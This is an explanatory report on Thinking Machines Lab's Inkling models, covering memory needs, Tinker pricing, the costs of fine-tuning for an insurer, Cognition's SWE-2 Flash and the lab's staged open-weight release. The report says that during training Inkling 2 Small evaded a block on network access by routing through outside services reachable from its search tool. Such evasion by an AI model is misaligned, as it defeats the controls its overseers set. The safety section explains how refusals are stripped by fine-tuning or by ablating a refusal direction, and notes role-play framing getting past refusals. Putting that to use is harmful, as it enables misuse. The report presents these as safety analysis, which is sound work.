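Thinking Machines Lab specifies at least 2 TB of memory for the first format and 600 GB for the second. NVIDIA puts the actual NVFP4 files at about 592 GB. They are probably larger than calculated because some sensitive parts stay at 16 bits. Keeping 3% of the weights at that precision would be enough to explain the difference.

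The chips also need memory for each active request's attention data, which grows with the length of the text. Four Nvidia B300 chips have about 1,150 GB, which leaves roughly half free for requests.

The table shows the lab's recommended configurations. The rent is based on an assumed price of $5 an hour for each B300, running all month (730 hours). Real rates depend on the provider and contract length.

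| Model and format | Memory needed | B300 chips | or H200 chips | Monthly rent for the B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, BF16 | 2 TB | 8 | 16 | $29,200 |
| Inkling, NVFP4 | 600 GB | 4 | 8 | $14,600 |
| Inkling-Small, BF16 | 600 GB | 4 | 8 | $14,600 |
| Inkling-Small, NVFP4 | 180 GB | 1 | 2 | $3,650 |

A firm that wants to run the model on its own premises can buy suitable servers. Dell's catalog page for Thinking Machines Lab's *thinkingmachines/Inkling-NVFP4* lists one server with H200 chips and another with B300s.

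Unsloth has compressed Inkling much further, to about 1 bit per weight. According to Hugging Face, the result is 86% smaller than the original but keeps only about 74% of its accuracy in picking the most likely next token. The home insurer could use this version to try out the model, but not to judge claims.

Training needs more memory than running the model. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, usually takes about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimizer state. For Inkling that is 15.6 TB, which requires at least 55 B300 GPUs. LoRA avoids most of this because only the small adapter needs gradients and optimizer state, but the original weights still have to be in memory.

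### Tinker's prices

Thinking Machines Lab charges separately for the tokens a model reads, writes and trains on. These were its prices per million tokens in November 2026, for the shortest context length of each model:

| Model | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | $1.87 | $4.68 | $5.61 |
| Inkling-Small | $0.58 | $1.44 | $1.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $2.21 | $5.49 | $4.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $1.65 | $7.50 | $6.60 |

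Training Inkling with a 256,000-token context costs $11.23, twice the price in the table. Input that the service has recently processed costs $0.374, which saves money when many requests begin with the same instructions.

Inkling's prices may still include a launch discount. The lab said in July that it was temporarily halving them, but its November list marks half-price offers on several Nemotron models and none on Inkling. Cloudflare's *Inkling 256K* lists $3.74 for input and $9.36 for output, exactly double the current prices. Those may be the full prices, or they may include an old surcharge for long contexts. A firm budgeting for a year would need to confirm whether the current prices are temporary.

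Prices on Tinker have also gone up. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) reported that the price of training Qwen3-8B would rise from $0.40 to $0.44 on 17 July. Huynh estimated that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models that a firm could train on its own. Beam, which sells GPU computing, published the article, but the estimate is plausible because a small model needs only one chip and little engineering.

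### The insurer's bill

Suppose the home insurer wants Inkling to read each claim file and draft a recommendation for the handler who decides. An average file has 6,000 tokens, and the recommendation has 600, including some brief reasoning. The insurer trains on its 20,000 closed claims and goes through them three times:

- 20,000 × 6,600 × 3 = 396 million tokens
- 396 × $5.61 = $2,222

Reinforcement learning would cost about the same at a modest scale. With 5,000 claims, 8 attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per attempt, the insurer would pay about $135 for input (if the cache works for repeated files), $374 for output and $1,795 for training, or $2,304 in total.

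The insurer then runs the model on 10,000 new claims a week, or about 43,300 claims, 260 million input tokens and 26 million output tokens a month. For comparison, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists three closed models: GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20, and GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12. These models are not fine-tuned on the insurer's rules, so the calculation adds 3,000 tokens of instructions per claim at OpenAI's discounted price for repeated input.

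| Option | Per claim | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling at Baseten's shared price | 0.84¢ | $365 |
| Inkling on Tinker | 1.40¢ | $608 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.98¢ | $858 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72¢ | $1,612 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.30¢ | $4,030 |
| Inkling on four rented B300s, always on | 33.7¢ | $14,600 |

The Baseten figure uses prices from LLM Reference, a comparison site, which lists $1.00 for input and $4.05 for output. The figure is for the unmodified Inkling, so a fine-tuned version will cost this little only if a host agrees to load the insurer's adapter on shared chips.

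Rented chips cost the same no matter how many claims arrive. At $5 an hour per chip, they become cheaper than Tinker at about 1.04 million claims a month, 24 times the insurer's volume. At $8 an hour, the threshold is about 1.7 million. The chips could probably handle the load, because a million claims a month averages only about 240 output tokens per second. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source program for running models, measured 140 tokens per second for each user on four similar chips, and 380 with the extra layers that predict several tokens ahead.

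If the recommendations can wait until evening, the insurer doesn't have to rent the chips all month. Even processing one claim at a time, at 140 tokens per second, the model would write a month's recommendations in about 52 hours, for roughly $1,030. Processing many claims together would cut the cost considerably, perhaps below Tinker's price. But to save a few hundred dollars a month, someone would have to start the servers, load the weights and deal with failures.

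Staff time matters more than any of these differences. If preparing the data and testing the model costs $20,000 in staff time, the fine-tuned Inkling on Tinker has to process about 960,000 claims before it becomes cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would take the insurer 22 months. Breaking even would take six and a half months against GPT-6 Astra and more than seven years against GPT-5.6 Terra.

With the same $20,000 of work, and GPT-5.6 Sol as the alternative, the cheapest option over the first year depends on volume:

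- **Below about 80,000 claims a month:** GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **From 80,000 to about 1 million:** a fine-tuned Inkling, paid for by the token.
- **Above about 1 million:** a fine-tuned Inkling on rented chips that run all the time.

The insurer is in the first group, so it should fine-tune only if the result is more accurate, or if it needs control over the model or its data. A firm in the middle group may also have trouble using Tinker for the whole job. Cloudflare says the access it offers through Tinker is for "low-traffic testing and internal use". The lab's separate service for running finished models offers Inkling at the same prices as Baseten, but in November it was still in beta and had a waitlist for production use.

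### Taking a fine-tuned model elsewhere

To use an adapter outside Tinker, customers must first save it in an export format. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* gives the command as `save_weights_external`, after which the service provides a temporary download link for each file. According to the lab's *tinker checkpoint* reference, customers cannot download checkpoints saved for running the model on Tinker, although some of the lab's older tutorials show how to download them. A firm should therefore export a copy at the end of each important run, and certainly before the lab retires the base model.

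The customer can then deploy the adapter in two ways. One, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Merge into a HuggingFace Model*, is to add the adapter's changes permanently to the original weights, which produces a model that doesn't need LoRA support. The software merges one file at a time, so the computer doesn't have to hold all of Inkling in memory, but the finished model takes up nearly 2 TB at 16 bits.

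The other way is to keep the adapter separate and load it alongside an unmodified Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 502* recommends this for vLLM and for SGLang, a similar program. Its example adapter, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, takes only 146 MB. The insurer could load one adapter for water damage and another for theft on the same four chips. Serving a single adapter is fastest, according to SGLang.

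At least one outside developer has published an adapter made this way. In *inkling-small-claude-code*, deburky used Tinker to train Inkling-Small on 284 coding conversations and gave instructions for running the adapter in vLLM on the 4-bit weights. The error on conversations kept out of training fell from 1.54 to 0.75, which shows that the model learned to imitate the conversations, but not that it writes better code. A firm that trains with 16-bit weights and then runs the adapter on 4-bit ones should repeat its tests, because the compression changes the model slightly.

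Many hosts offer Inkling, but fewer will run a customer's fine-tuned version. Baseten's *Meet Inkling* lists both a shared service and dedicated deployments, with chips reserved for one customer. A merged model needs a dedicated deployment, which costs about as much as renting the chips. Sail Research can load an adapter directly from a Tinker download link, which may be cheaper, but a firm would need to confirm that Sail supports Inkling.

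Doubleword's decision to drop Inkling on 30 October shows why a firm should not rely on one host. Doubleword had charged $1.20 for input and $4.00 for output, close to Baseten's prices. Its suggested replacement, Nemotron 3 Ultra, cannot use an Inkling adapter, so a customer with a fine-tuned Inkling would have had to find another host or train again. Training again would cost the insurer about another $2,000 in computing, and the handlers would have to retest the model.

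The insurer can prepare for this by keeping its own copies of the adapter, the training data, the test claims and Inkling's weights. Storing 592 GB is cheap. It should also run the model once on a second host before it needs to.

### Inkling-Small

The lab released the full version of Inkling-Small on 30 July 2026, two weeks after Inkling. It has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token, so it is a little over a quarter of Inkling's size. It also accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines Lab published these scores for the two models:

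| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, July version | 40 | 41 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 54.4% | 45.5% |
| Audio MC (spoken conversation) | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| Tau 3 Banking (customer service at a bank) | 15.5% | 23.7% |
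| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 20.6% | 43.9% |

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) gives several reasons why the smaller model does so well. Its training started later, so the lab could improve the mix of pretraining data and the training method. The lab then used on-policy distillation with Inkling as the teacher, followed by two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The lab did not measure how much each step contributed. Inkling might well have caught up on coding with the same two weeks of training.

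Distillation did not transfer Inkling's factual knowledge. The difference on the banking test may matter more to the insurer, which also has rules that a model must follow with customers. The lab recommends audio of under 2 minutes for Inkling-Small and under 20 minutes for Inkling. Most calls to a claims line last longer than 2 minutes, so the insurer would have to split them or use the larger model.

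For most other tasks, Inkling-Small is the better place to start. It often uses fewer tokens as well as fewer parameters. On GDPval-AA, the test of realistic office work, it scored slightly higher than Inkling with 23,000 tokens per task instead of 28,600. The amount of calculation for output is roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens:

- Inkling-Small: 2 × 12 billion × 23,000 ≈ 550 trillion operations
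- Inkling: 2 × 41 billion × 28,600 ≈ 2,350 trillion operations

On Tinker, the insurer would pay $685 to train Inkling-Small and $188 a month to run it, compared with $2,222 and $608 for Inkling. It could also run Inkling-Small on more kinds of hardware. The vLLM recipe for *Inkling Small* includes options for four of Nvidia's older H100s or a single AMD MI355X. Hugging Face rents out a ready-made setup with eight smaller Nvidia chips for $22 an hour, or about $16,000 for a full month. That is far more than one B300 would cost, but the setup shuts down when nobody is using it and has enough memory for many users at once.

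The lab thus weakened the case for Inkling within two weeks. A firm should try Inkling-Small first, though Inkling is still better for long recordings and questions that depend on broad knowledge.

### Cognition's SWE-2 Flash

The most ambitious published attempt to build on the lab's models also used Inkling-Small. On 4 November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) announced a coding model that the company trained from Inkling-Small for Devin, its software-engineering agent.

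Cognition began with what it calls mid-training, which works like further pretraining, on a few trillion tokens of code, scientific articles, blogs and other text. To choose the mix, it ran short trials and compared how many tokens each candidate needed to reach the same error on coding data kept out of training. For example, if one mix needed 8 billion tokens and another needed 10 billion, the first was 25% more efficient (10 ÷ 8 = 1.25). Cognition used the scarcest and best data last.

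For the large-scale reinforcement learning that followed, Cognition checked the instructions, software environments and grading programs for its practice tasks, and added new types of tasks. It credits most of the improvement at this stage to better and more varied tasks rather than to changes in the training method.

| Test | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | GLM 5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
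|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% | 14.2% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4% | 60.1% | 63.4% | 77.0% | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9% | 20.0% | 41.8% | 42.3% | 39.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.7% | 89.2% | 84.3% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 27.4% | 50.0% | 56.5% | 71.0% | 56.5% |
| ExploitBench | 11.3% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 31.1% | 38.0% |

The gains over Inkling-Small are too large and consistent to be chance. Cognition's starting score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also matches the lab's published score, so Cognition did not inflate its gain on that benchmark by testing the original model badly. These results are the clearest evidence so far that an outside company can turn one of the lab's models into a much stronger specialized product.

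SWE-2 Flash compares less well with other companies' models. Anthropic's small closed model, Claude Haiku 5.5, beat it on five of these six tests. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored about twice as high as SWE-2 Flash on Terminal-Bench 4.0. SWE-2 Flash led both on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's own benchmark. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes a demanding test in which a solution gets no credit if it fails any essential requirement. But Cognition also designed the training tasks, so the test and the tasks probably reflect the same idea of good code.

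Cognition's claim that SWE-2 Flash outperforms all American open-weight models is nearly right, but Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is about three times as large, scored higher on SWE-Atlas QA (54.0% to 50.0%) and tied it on DeepSWE.

Cognition did not give another base model the same training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success is due to Inkling-Small. A Qwen or Nemotron model of similar size might have done as well or better. The project is also unlike most Tinker customers' work. At Tinker's price for Inkling-Small, training on three trillion tokens would cost about $5.2 million, and the insurer's 20,000 claims would be a tiny fraction of that data. The project does show the value of open weights to a company with that kind of budget, because owners of closed models rarely let customers train them further on trillions of tokens.

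Cognition calls SWE-2 Flash "fully American", and origin matters to some of the governments and businesses it hopes to sell to. The label needs qualifying because Inkling-Small learned partly from Inkling, and some of Inkling's first post-training examples came from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

In Devin, SWE-2 Flash costs one-fifth as much as SWE-2, a model ten times its size, and runs three times as fast. Cognition has not published the weights, because it also trained the model for cybersecurity work and worries that attackers would use it. The company plans to share them with selected companies and researchers, who could then fine-tune the model and run it on their own servers, as Apache 2.0 allows.

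Cognition still chose a Chinese base for its strongest model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published on 24 November, describes a model trained from Kimi K3 that scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.0% for SWE-2 Flash.

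## Staged release and the second generation, autumn 2026

The same kind of training that teaches Inkling an insurer's categories can also teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Thinking Machines Lab can suspend a Tinker customer who tries this, but it can't suspend someone who has downloaded the weights, and it can't recall the weights. In late July the lab proposed opening up new models in steps, and in November it did so with Inkling 2 Small, the first model of its second generation.

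### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Models mostly learn to refuse during post-training, so later training can undo it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a paper that Thinking Machines Lab cites, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that this refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins "I can't help with that" goes on to refuse, while one that begins "Sure, you will need" tends to go on helping. Training that shifts only those opening words can therefore change the whole answer.

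People who hold the weights can also remove refusals without fine-tuning. Inside the model, each token is a long list of numbers, h. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024), which the lab also cites, refusing depends largely on one direction among those numbers. If r is a vector of length 1 that points in that direction, software can subtract it as the model runs:

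h′ = h − (h · r)r

The product h · r measures how far h points toward refusal. The subtraction removes that component and leaves the rest of h unchanged, so the model keeps most of its abilities but rarely refuses.

A firm can also weaken refusals by accident. None of the home insurer's 20,000 training claims ends with a refusal. If the insurer later uses the trained model in a chat service for policyholders, the model might explain how to make a slow leak look like a burst pipe, which the original would perhaps have refused to do. The insurer can check for this by sending the same few hundred harmful and harmless requests to the model before and after training. If the trained model complies with harmful requests that the original refused, adding some refusals to the training data may help.

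### Safety tests before the July release

For Inkling's model card, Thinking Machines Lab ran FORTRESS, a benchmark that pairs hostile requests on subjects such as weapons and terrorism with harmless ones on similar subjects. Each group is scored separately, and high scores on both mean that the model seldom gave dangerous help and seldom refused harmless requests.

| Model | Hostile requests | Harmless requests |
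|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling scored 78% on the hostile requests, higher than any other open-weight model in the comparison, though its lead over Nemotron is negligible. Claude Fable 5 was much safer, but it failed on almost half of the harmless requests, which would frustrate staff who handle arson and poisoning claims. Every model scored at least 98% on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, so it hardly distinguishes them.

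These scores apply to Inkling as released. Because anyone can remove the refusals, the lab also had to find out what the model could do without them. It tested versions with suppressed refusals and ran a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model was capable of. Four outside organizations had early access as well:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders.
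- FAR.AI tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

The lab's own tests of harmful content covered 17 languages and used text, images and audio, since a model might refuse a typed request but accept the same request as a recording. The lab concluded that Inkling would give someone planning harm no significant help beyond what existing open-weight models gave.

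It did find that Inkling sometimes complied when a harmful request was framed as role-play or made indirectly. Thinking Machines Lab advises firms to add a separate filter rather than rely on refusals alone. One such filter is Llama Guard, which classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. If the model failed on 22% of hostile requests and a filter stopped 80% of those failures, 4.4% of hostile requests would still succeed. The real figure would probably be higher, because a clever role-play can get past both the model and the filter.

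Outside filters suit customized models well, since fine-tuning the model doesn't alter the filter. The insurer should have one on any service the public can reach. A filter helps protect a firm from its own users, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads the weights to misuse them and runs the model without a filter.

### "A Safe Path to Open Weights"

The lab turned to that problem on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Thinking Machines Lab argues there that a safe release depends on the model and on how well the rest of society can defend itself, and that widening access gradually gives defenders time to prepare. It describes several kinds of access:

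| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted defenders | Prompt the model | Find weaknesses and patch systems before attackers have the model |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune it | Build tools that detect attacks or repair software |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine its internal workings | Learn how safeguards fail and how dangerous a retrained model could become |
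| The public | Use it under monitoring | Show how people misuse it while the lab can still block them |
| Everyone | Download the weights | Run and alter it freely |

The first row follows the example of Anthropic, which gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write working attacks. For the second row, the lab points to the winners of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest. They fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities.

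Tinker fits between prompting and open weights. A customer who can fine-tune a hosted model can make it more dangerous than one who can only prompt it, but the host can watch the training, keep its safeguards in place and cut off access. The lab says this arrangement preserves most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial interest in that view because it sells hosted fine-tuning. An insurer that wanted open weights mainly to keep its claims files in the building can't do that with hosted fine-tuning.

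The lab says the stages need not end in a release. It will choose the most open option the evidence supports and then reassess. It is also interested in whether developers can leave dangerous specialist knowledge out of a model, for instance by filtering the pretraining data, because fine-tuning can restore an ability that was only hidden. Early results are encouraging, but a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed.

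In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. One suggested project would test whether fine-tuning can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems while barely improving its skill at attacking them. At the November price for Inkling-Small, $50,000 would pay for training on about 29 billion tokens, which is more than enough for most academic experiments.

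### Objections to the approach

The lab admits it has not decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready. It promised a more detailed framework. Until it publishes one, outsiders cannot predict its decisions or show that it has broken its own rule. A closed period also benefits the lab commercially.

Judging a model against those already available lets small increases in danger add up. The lab's reasoning is sensible for any single release, since withholding a weaker model achieves little if an attacker can download GLM-5.2 today. But if ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase is large, even though each developer can truthfully say it added little. The standard also depends on the least careful developer, whose release loosens it for everyone else.

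*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), which was not written about this lab, calls for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, with an exemption for models used only internally. Gold thinks such a law would slow AI development, at real cost to the companies. It would have prevented the lab from offering Inkling 2 Small on Tinker without also releasing the weights. The law would end the advantage that staged release gives the host, but it would also remove the period in which a company can still withdraw a dangerous model.

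In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) worries that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the US to make safer ones a national priority. On this view, each month an American lab delays a release leaves more developers building on Chinese models. Hedlin also cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by only four to seven months. Defenders with early access to a frontier model therefore have perhaps half a year before similar abilities are free to download. A lab that holds back its own model for a week extends that time by about 3% to 6%, and only if its model would have been the first to close the gap.

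### Inkling 2 Small's week on Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November and cited the July post as its reason for keeping the weights closed at first. Customers could immediately prompt and fine-tune the model on Tinker. The lab planned to publish the weights the next week, once outside safety testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) were complete, and published them about a week after the launch. By 13 November, ModelIndex.ai's *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five other companies hosting the model. Four matched the lab's token prices for uncached input and output, and Prime Intellect charged half as much.

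This was a fairly light version of the July plan. Tinker's customers could fine-tune the model while the outside testers were still working, so the stages overlapped. A week is long enough to run prepared tests, but hardly long enough to notice new patterns of misuse, let alone build defenses against them. The lab had also named the likely week of release before it had the final results, which fits poorly with its principle that release should never be automatic. In the lab's favor, the stronger Kimi models were already available to download, so a longer delay would probably have prevented little harm.

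Customers took a small risk during the closed period because they could download their fine-tuned checkpoints only when the lab released the base weights. If the tests had found a serious problem, an insurer that had just finished training would have had a model that worked only on Tinker.

A different problem had come up earlier, during training. According to the lab's account, relayed by 凤凰网, a monitoring program found that the model had got around a block on network access by using outside services that its search tool could reach. The lab paused training, tightened its infrastructure, removed the tasks that needed the network and added a check before every tool call, then resumed. A firm that uses reinforcement learning to train an agent with tools should expect similar attempts, because its scoring rule rewards whatever works, and it needs to restrict the tools as well as read the scores.

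The lab says it trained Inkling 2 Small to invent fewer results and ignore fewer instructions. On the lab's internal measure of this misbehavior, where lower is better, the new model scored 14.9, compared with 75.2 for Inkling-Small and 0.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Part of the training rewarded the model for giving up on tasks it could not complete. Another part resembled the self-distillation described earlier, but the teacher's prompt contained rules of conduct instead of an expert's answer. A firm could try this second method to repair refusals after fine-tuning, using the original model with safety rules in its prompt as the teacher.

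### A larger "Small" model

Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small. It uses 17 billion of them for each token, compared with 12 billion for Inkling-Small and 41 billion for Inkling. The lab describes it as one of a series of models of different sizes.

Its pretraining used 12.2 trillion tokens, about 27% of Inkling's 45 trillion. The first stage used 8.4 trillion tokens and took 68 hours, and the second used 3.8 trillion tokens of better and more recent material. The lab then added examples of reasoning and of agents at work, some of them generated by the Chinese model Kimi K3, so firms with rules about a model's origins face the same question as with Inkling.

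Thinking Machines Lab also changed its reinforcement learning. For Inkling, it had trained reasoning and agent skills separately and then merged them by distillation. This time it trained everything in one run, which took 2,048 GPUs nine days and produced more than 17 million attempts. Half of the attempts lasted longer than 8 minutes, and 1% took more than 4 hours. Besides checking whether code passed its tests, the lab had a second model grade how Inkling 2 Small approached the problem in many tasks. A customer could do the same when it matters how a model reaches an answer, for example if the insurer wants it to read the policy before recommending a payment.

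At Tinker's prices, training the new model on the insurer's 396 million tokens would cost $594, compared with $685 for Inkling-Small, and processing a month's claims would cost $104, compared with $188. This assumes that the new model's answers would be as long as Inkling-Small's, which is doubtful. If it wrote four times as much, the monthly cost would rise to $182, almost as much as Inkling-Small's. The new model's weights take about 334 GB in the 4-bit format, so a firm hosting it would need at least two B300 chips, while Inkling-Small needs one.

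### Two customization tests

In July, the lab had only indirect evidence that its models learn quickly from fine-tuning, but in November it published a direct comparison. According to 凤凰网, the lab trained several models to analyze investments using companies' public earnings calls. Each model trained on Tinker for 200 steps of reinforcement learning with the same data and algorithm, and the lab tuned the learning rate for each. It ran the Inkling models three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps to reach the level that Inkling-Small reached after 200, and it finished higher.

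This is a much better test than the July chart because the separate learning rates and repeated runs make it unlikely that poor settings or luck explain the difference. It is close to the experiment a firm would want before choosing a base model.

Fewer steps don't necessarily mean a lower bill, though. Training on a million tokens costs $1.50 with Inkling 2 Small and $1.73 with Inkling-Small. If both models use N million tokens per step, the charges for training tokens are:

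- Inkling 2 Small: 75 × N × $1.50 = $112.50 × N
- Inkling-Small: 200 × N × $1.73 = $346 × N

The new model then costs about a third as much, but it loses that advantage if its attempts are more than about three times as long. 凤凰网 quotes only the steps, but the lab also plotted the models' scores against estimated cost, which is more useful to a customer.

The result also shows only that the lab has improved on its own earlier model. A firm deciding between Inkling 2 Small and a Qwen or DeepSeek model needs to know how the other model did on the same task. The lab chose this task from several based on customers' needs, and one success in finance doesn't show that the model would learn as fast from insurance claims or legal contracts.

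In the second test, the demonstration mentioned earlier, Inkling 2 Small spent 4 hours 17 minutes and $426 training Qwen3.5-4B to forecast series of numbers such as Wikipedia page views, and cut the errors by about 15%. Proximal, a US startup that supplies data for AI training, had built the task for the lab. The final test used data from August and September that Qwen3.5-4B had not trained on.

Perhaps most impressively, Inkling 2 Small detected and corrected an error in its evaluation program that an inexperienced employee could easily miss. The program requested eight forecasts of each series but used the same random seed for all eight. This can produce identical forecasts, which would hide the model's uncertainty.

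Still, the only reported baseline is an untrained 4-billion-parameter language model. Many series repeat from week to week, so a program that copies last week's figures might do as well, at no cost. A comparison with that method would show whether the $426 bought anything useful. The demonstration is also a single run, and a company would naturally choose one that went well.

PostTrainBench is a broader test of how well AI agents can train other models. Thinking Machines Lab's own results put Inkling 2 Small at 31.9%, about the same as Kimi K3 (31.5%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (30.5%) but below GLM-5.3-Flash (36.8%). A firm that wants an AI agent to do its fine-tuning therefore has other choices, and it can use one model to train another.

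### Audio, images and the tokenizer

Inkling 2 Small cannot process audio, which is surprising because audio was where Inkling differed most from other open-weight models. The lab gave no reason. An insurer that wants to use recorded calls has to either transcribe them first, which discards tone of voice, or stay with the first generation. PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a Korean developer's comparison of the two generations, lists several other changes.

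One change in Inkling 2 Small is a separate image encoder with 292 million parameters. In the first models, the layers that handled text also interpreted images. The encoder cuts each image into patches of 20 × 20 pixels and combines them in groups of four. Each group covers 40 × 40 pixels, as before, so a photo of 1,000 × 800 pixels still becomes 500 inputs to the main model.

The new model is better at understanding images in general, scoring 81.6% on MMMU Pro, a test of college problems with pictures, compared with Inkling's 73.5%. But because it uses a separate encoder, it lacks the customization advantage described earlier. A firm that wants to distinguish a split hose from a corroded joint should therefore test the new model on its own photos instead of relying on the higher score.

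The lab also changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Neither the launch post nor the model card mentions this. The Korean developer found the change in the Tinker Cookbook's code and measured that the same Korean text took about 31% more tokens than with Inkling-Small. For Korean text, the effective price of training is therefore $1.50 × 1.31 = $1.97, compared with $1.73 for the same text on the older model. A context window of a given size also holds about 24% less Korean text. Other languages may differ, so a firm should count the tokens in a sample of its own documents before it budgets.

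A new tokenizer also complicates distillation between the generations. Distilling Inkling 2 Small into Inkling-Small would need a method such as GOLD, because the two models split text into tokens differently. As with any new model, customers have to train new adapters, though they can reuse their training examples and test cases.

### Inkling 2 Mini

On 20 November the lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough for a firm to run and train on a single graphics card. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives its size as about 26 billion parameters, with 3 billion active. The model accepts text and images and handles up to a million tokens.

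The model saves memory by running each token through some of its layers three times before moving on. For example, a hypothetical 30-layer model that ran 10 of its layers three times would do the work of 50 layers while storing only 30. Looping doesn't reduce computation, so the extra passes still take time. It may also affect fine-tuning, because an adapter on a repeated layer acts on each token three times. A small change there could have a larger effect than the same change elsewhere.

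Mini could help our insurer more than the larger Inkling models could. Tinker's standard terms prohibit uploading the medical and financial details in claims files, and training Inkling in-house takes a cluster of expensive chips. Unsloth, which makes free training software, says in its *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* that a card with 22 GB of memory is enough to train Mini. Its method compresses the original weights to 4 bits each, about 14.4 GB in total, and trains a LoRA adapter on top.

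In the guide's timings, a step with four examples of 2,048 tokens took 9.09 seconds on one A100, an older data-center chip. At that speed, three passes through 20,000 claims would take 15,000 steps, or roughly 38 hours. The insurer uses only 300 tokens per claim for routing, so the real time should be shorter. Full claim files of 6,600 tokens would need more memory and time than Unsloth's test did.

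The training is affordable on these figures, but they don't measure how good the result would be. With so few active parameters, Mini will probably be better at routing than at drafting a sound recommendation from a long file. The insurer could train Mini on the claims in-house first and pay for a larger model only if tests show a need.

A firm that does this pays the lab nothing. Mini also tests the lab's safety policy in a new way. Its weights were apparently public from the start, without a closed period on Tinker. In July the lab said it considers both how capable a model is and whether the model's accessibility makes harmful abilities easier to use. Few people can retrain a model the size of Inkling at home, but anyone with a good graphics card can retrain Mini, including to remove its refusals. The lab presumably found the release acceptable because Mini's abilities are limited.

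### A higher score on a harder index

In its November post, the lab reported that Inkling 2 Small had scored 31 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Inkling scores only 12. Inkling's July score of 41 came from an easier version of the index, so it can't be compared directly with the 31.

| Model | July index | November index |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 41 | 12 |
| Inkling-Small | 40 | 13 |
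| Inkling 2 Small | – | 31 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model | – | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 65 |

Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points higher than Inkling-Small on the new version. Artificial Analysis said in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that the planned release would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. It was still far behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, published later in November.

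The largest gains came on tasks that resemble office work. On AA-Briefcase, where a model produces spreadsheets, presentations and memos over a long assignment, Inkling 2 Small passed 50% of the checks, compared with 20% for Inkling-Small. It was rated 1527, above Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, which was rated 1439. On AutomationBench, which tests automated business tasks, the score rose from 5% to 46%.

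Inkling 2 Small was also more likely than Inkling-Small to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly. On Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, it attempted 53% of the questions, down from 77%, and wrong answers fell from roughly 41 in every 100 questions to 18. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 32% to 34%.

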